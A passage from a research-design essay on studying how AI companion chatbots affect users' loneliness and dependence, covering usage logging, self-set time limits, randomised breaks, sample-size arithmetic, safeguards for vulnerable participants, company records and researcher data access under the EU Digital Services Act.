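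With consent, the researchers would log the start and end of each session, whether a notification came just before it, how long people stayed after saying goodbye, and every limit they set or overrode. They would also log deletions, cancellations and returns. The records should come from the account rather than one phone. In the phone experiment, people who could set limits reported using the restricted apps for about four more minutes a day on other devices, though this could be chance. The study would also need to record use of other chatbots, since someone whose companion is unavailable can confide in ChatGPT. The researchers would count calls and messages to other people, without recording their content, to check what participants report about their social lives.

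*SwitchTube* notes that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, so the limits would make users wait several minutes before continuing. Anyone in distress could override the wait immediately. The researchers would count these overrides separately, because using one to get help is not a failure of self-control.

The limits last a year to help measure how accumulated use directly affects a person's life, which the phone experiment could not do. Allcott and colleagues note that people who reduce their screen time for longer might find more peace of mind or miss their online contacts. A year of lower use among people who happened to get the option would give evidence on this, if enough of them kept using the limits.

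Researchers still can't randomly assign how long people remain users, but they could partly address this weakness by repeating the break a year later among the newcomers who stayed. If a break helps the same people more in their second year than it did in their first months, differences between those who stay and those who leave can't be the reason. However, if only 600 remained, with 300 in each group, the second trial would reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more.

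### How many people it needs

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.10, about the size of the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, n is about 1,570.

Measuring loneliness at the start reduces the number of people needed, because much of the difference between people existed before the study. If loneliness at the start has a correlation of 0.7 with loneliness at the end, researchers can remove 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the final scores, and they then need about 800 people per group.

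A difference in effect between new and long-standing users is much harder to detect. Each effect is estimated from only half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore requires four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size, or about 3,200 per group even with the baseline measure. For a difference of 0.20, 800 per group would be enough.

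The figure of 3,200 per group counts only people who finish the study and follow the rules. If one in five people in the break group kept chatting and got no benefit, the average effect would fall from 0.10 to 0.08, and the study would need 56% more people. With 20% dropout as well, it would need about 6,250 per group, or 12,500 altogether. Testing the limits requires no additional participants, because the two random draws are independent and everyone takes part in both comparisons. This works if limits and breaks don't strongly change each other's effects. In the phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues found no significant interaction between the payments and the limits.

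Researchers can partly control dropout. Only about 6% of the phone experiment's participants left after learning which group they were in. Allcott and colleagues held back most of the payment until the end and ran two surveys before the treatments began, so that unreliable people would leave early. They also asked everyone to either drop out at that point or commit to finishing.

The average effect of limits could be small even if they help dependent users substantially. Suppose limits improve dependent users' wellbeing by 0.5 standard deviations and do nothing for anyone else. In the invented example, 13.5% of retained users are dependent, so the average effect is 0.07 and the study needs about 3,500 people per group without a baseline measure. Among retained users who also repeatedly override their own limits, 38% are dependent, so the average effect is 0.19 and the study needs about 430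 per group. A smaller trial restricted to users who repeatedly override their limits may therefore be the best first step, though its results would not apply to everyone else.

### Protecting the people most at risk

A sudden break could do the most harm to the users who could teach researchers the most about dependence. Anyone who is currently suicidal, or who relies on the chatbot during crises, should not take part in the paid break. They could still complete surveys and, if they wanted, set limits on their use that they could lift at once. Researchers would then learn little about how a break affects the most vulnerable users, but that limitation is reasonable because it avoids endangering them.

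Participants should be able to end the break at any time without losing their payment for the surveys. They should know the exact date when the companion will return, and the company should guarantee that the companion's memory and manner will be the same, since uncertainty about a removal seems to prolong distress. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare continuously. A trial that removes a companion has an even greater need for such monitoring, and it also needs a contact person for participants and an independent group that can stop the study.

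A payment large enough to tempt the most attached users might also pressure someone short of money into giving up something she needs. Researchers could instead offer a moderate sum and keep people who refuse it in the rest of the study, to learn at least how their use and wellbeing differ from everyone else's.

### What companies already hold

A company's ordinary records contain most of the behavioural data for these tests, including sessions, subscriptions, deletions, returns and which notifications people opened. Many companies also run randomised tests of new features, as Chai Research did when it trained its chatbot to keep people talking. A company that has switched off notifications for a random group of users could survey both groups to learn whether the extra sessions prompted by notifications left anyone better off.

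Companies usually don't know how often a user sees her friends, how long she intended to chat or whether she enjoyed it, but they could ask. OpenAI linked survey answers to account records in its study of voice users, so the method is practical, at least for a large firm. Retention figures would be more informative if companies published them by month of joining, with a clear definition of an active user, along with the share of people who return after deleting their accounts and the share who override limits they set for themselves.

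### What outside researchers can get

Researchers can learn a lot without a company's help by asking users to share their records. About three quarters of those who answered the follow-up to the ChatGPT experiment shared theirs. The rest may differ in ways that matter, since people embarrassed by how much they chat have a reason to refuse. Recruitment is also slow. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to get 625 participants, and at that rate a study of 12,500 would have to screen about 158,000. A company could instead draw a random sample of accounts by joining date, including closed ones if it still has contact details and is allowed to use them.

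Some researchers will soon have a legal right to request data about ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the law's strictest tier. It is the first AI chatbot to receive this status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The new duties apply from January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vetted researchers will then be able to request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to mental wellbeing, and to judge whether OpenAI's measures against those risks are adequate. Other researchers can request only data that is already publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

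This may not cover the conversations that matter here. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, but someone who talks to it about her divorce may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but nobody has settled the question.

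To apply, researchers must show a national regulator that they meet the law's conditions, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. It handles much of this work because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says the data can include internal documents and the history of what a platform recommended to each user. A researcher could therefore try asking OpenAI for the results of tests it has already run on features that bring people back. The law only provides access to data, so a researcher could not use it to make OpenAI offer time limits or run a new trial.

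Companies can also resist. They must publish inventories of the data they hold, but the inventories need not be complete. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that researchers and regulators have little opportunity to check whether a company's objection to a request is justified. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year of the separate right to public data, researchers encountered inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data.

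Companion apps are mostly outside these rules. The strictest tier is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Reuters, *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to adhere to EU's "very large platform" rules*). ChatGPT was the first chatbot to enter it. Researchers who want to know what happened to people who left Replika or Character.AI still have to find those people themselves or rely on the companies to share data voluntarily.
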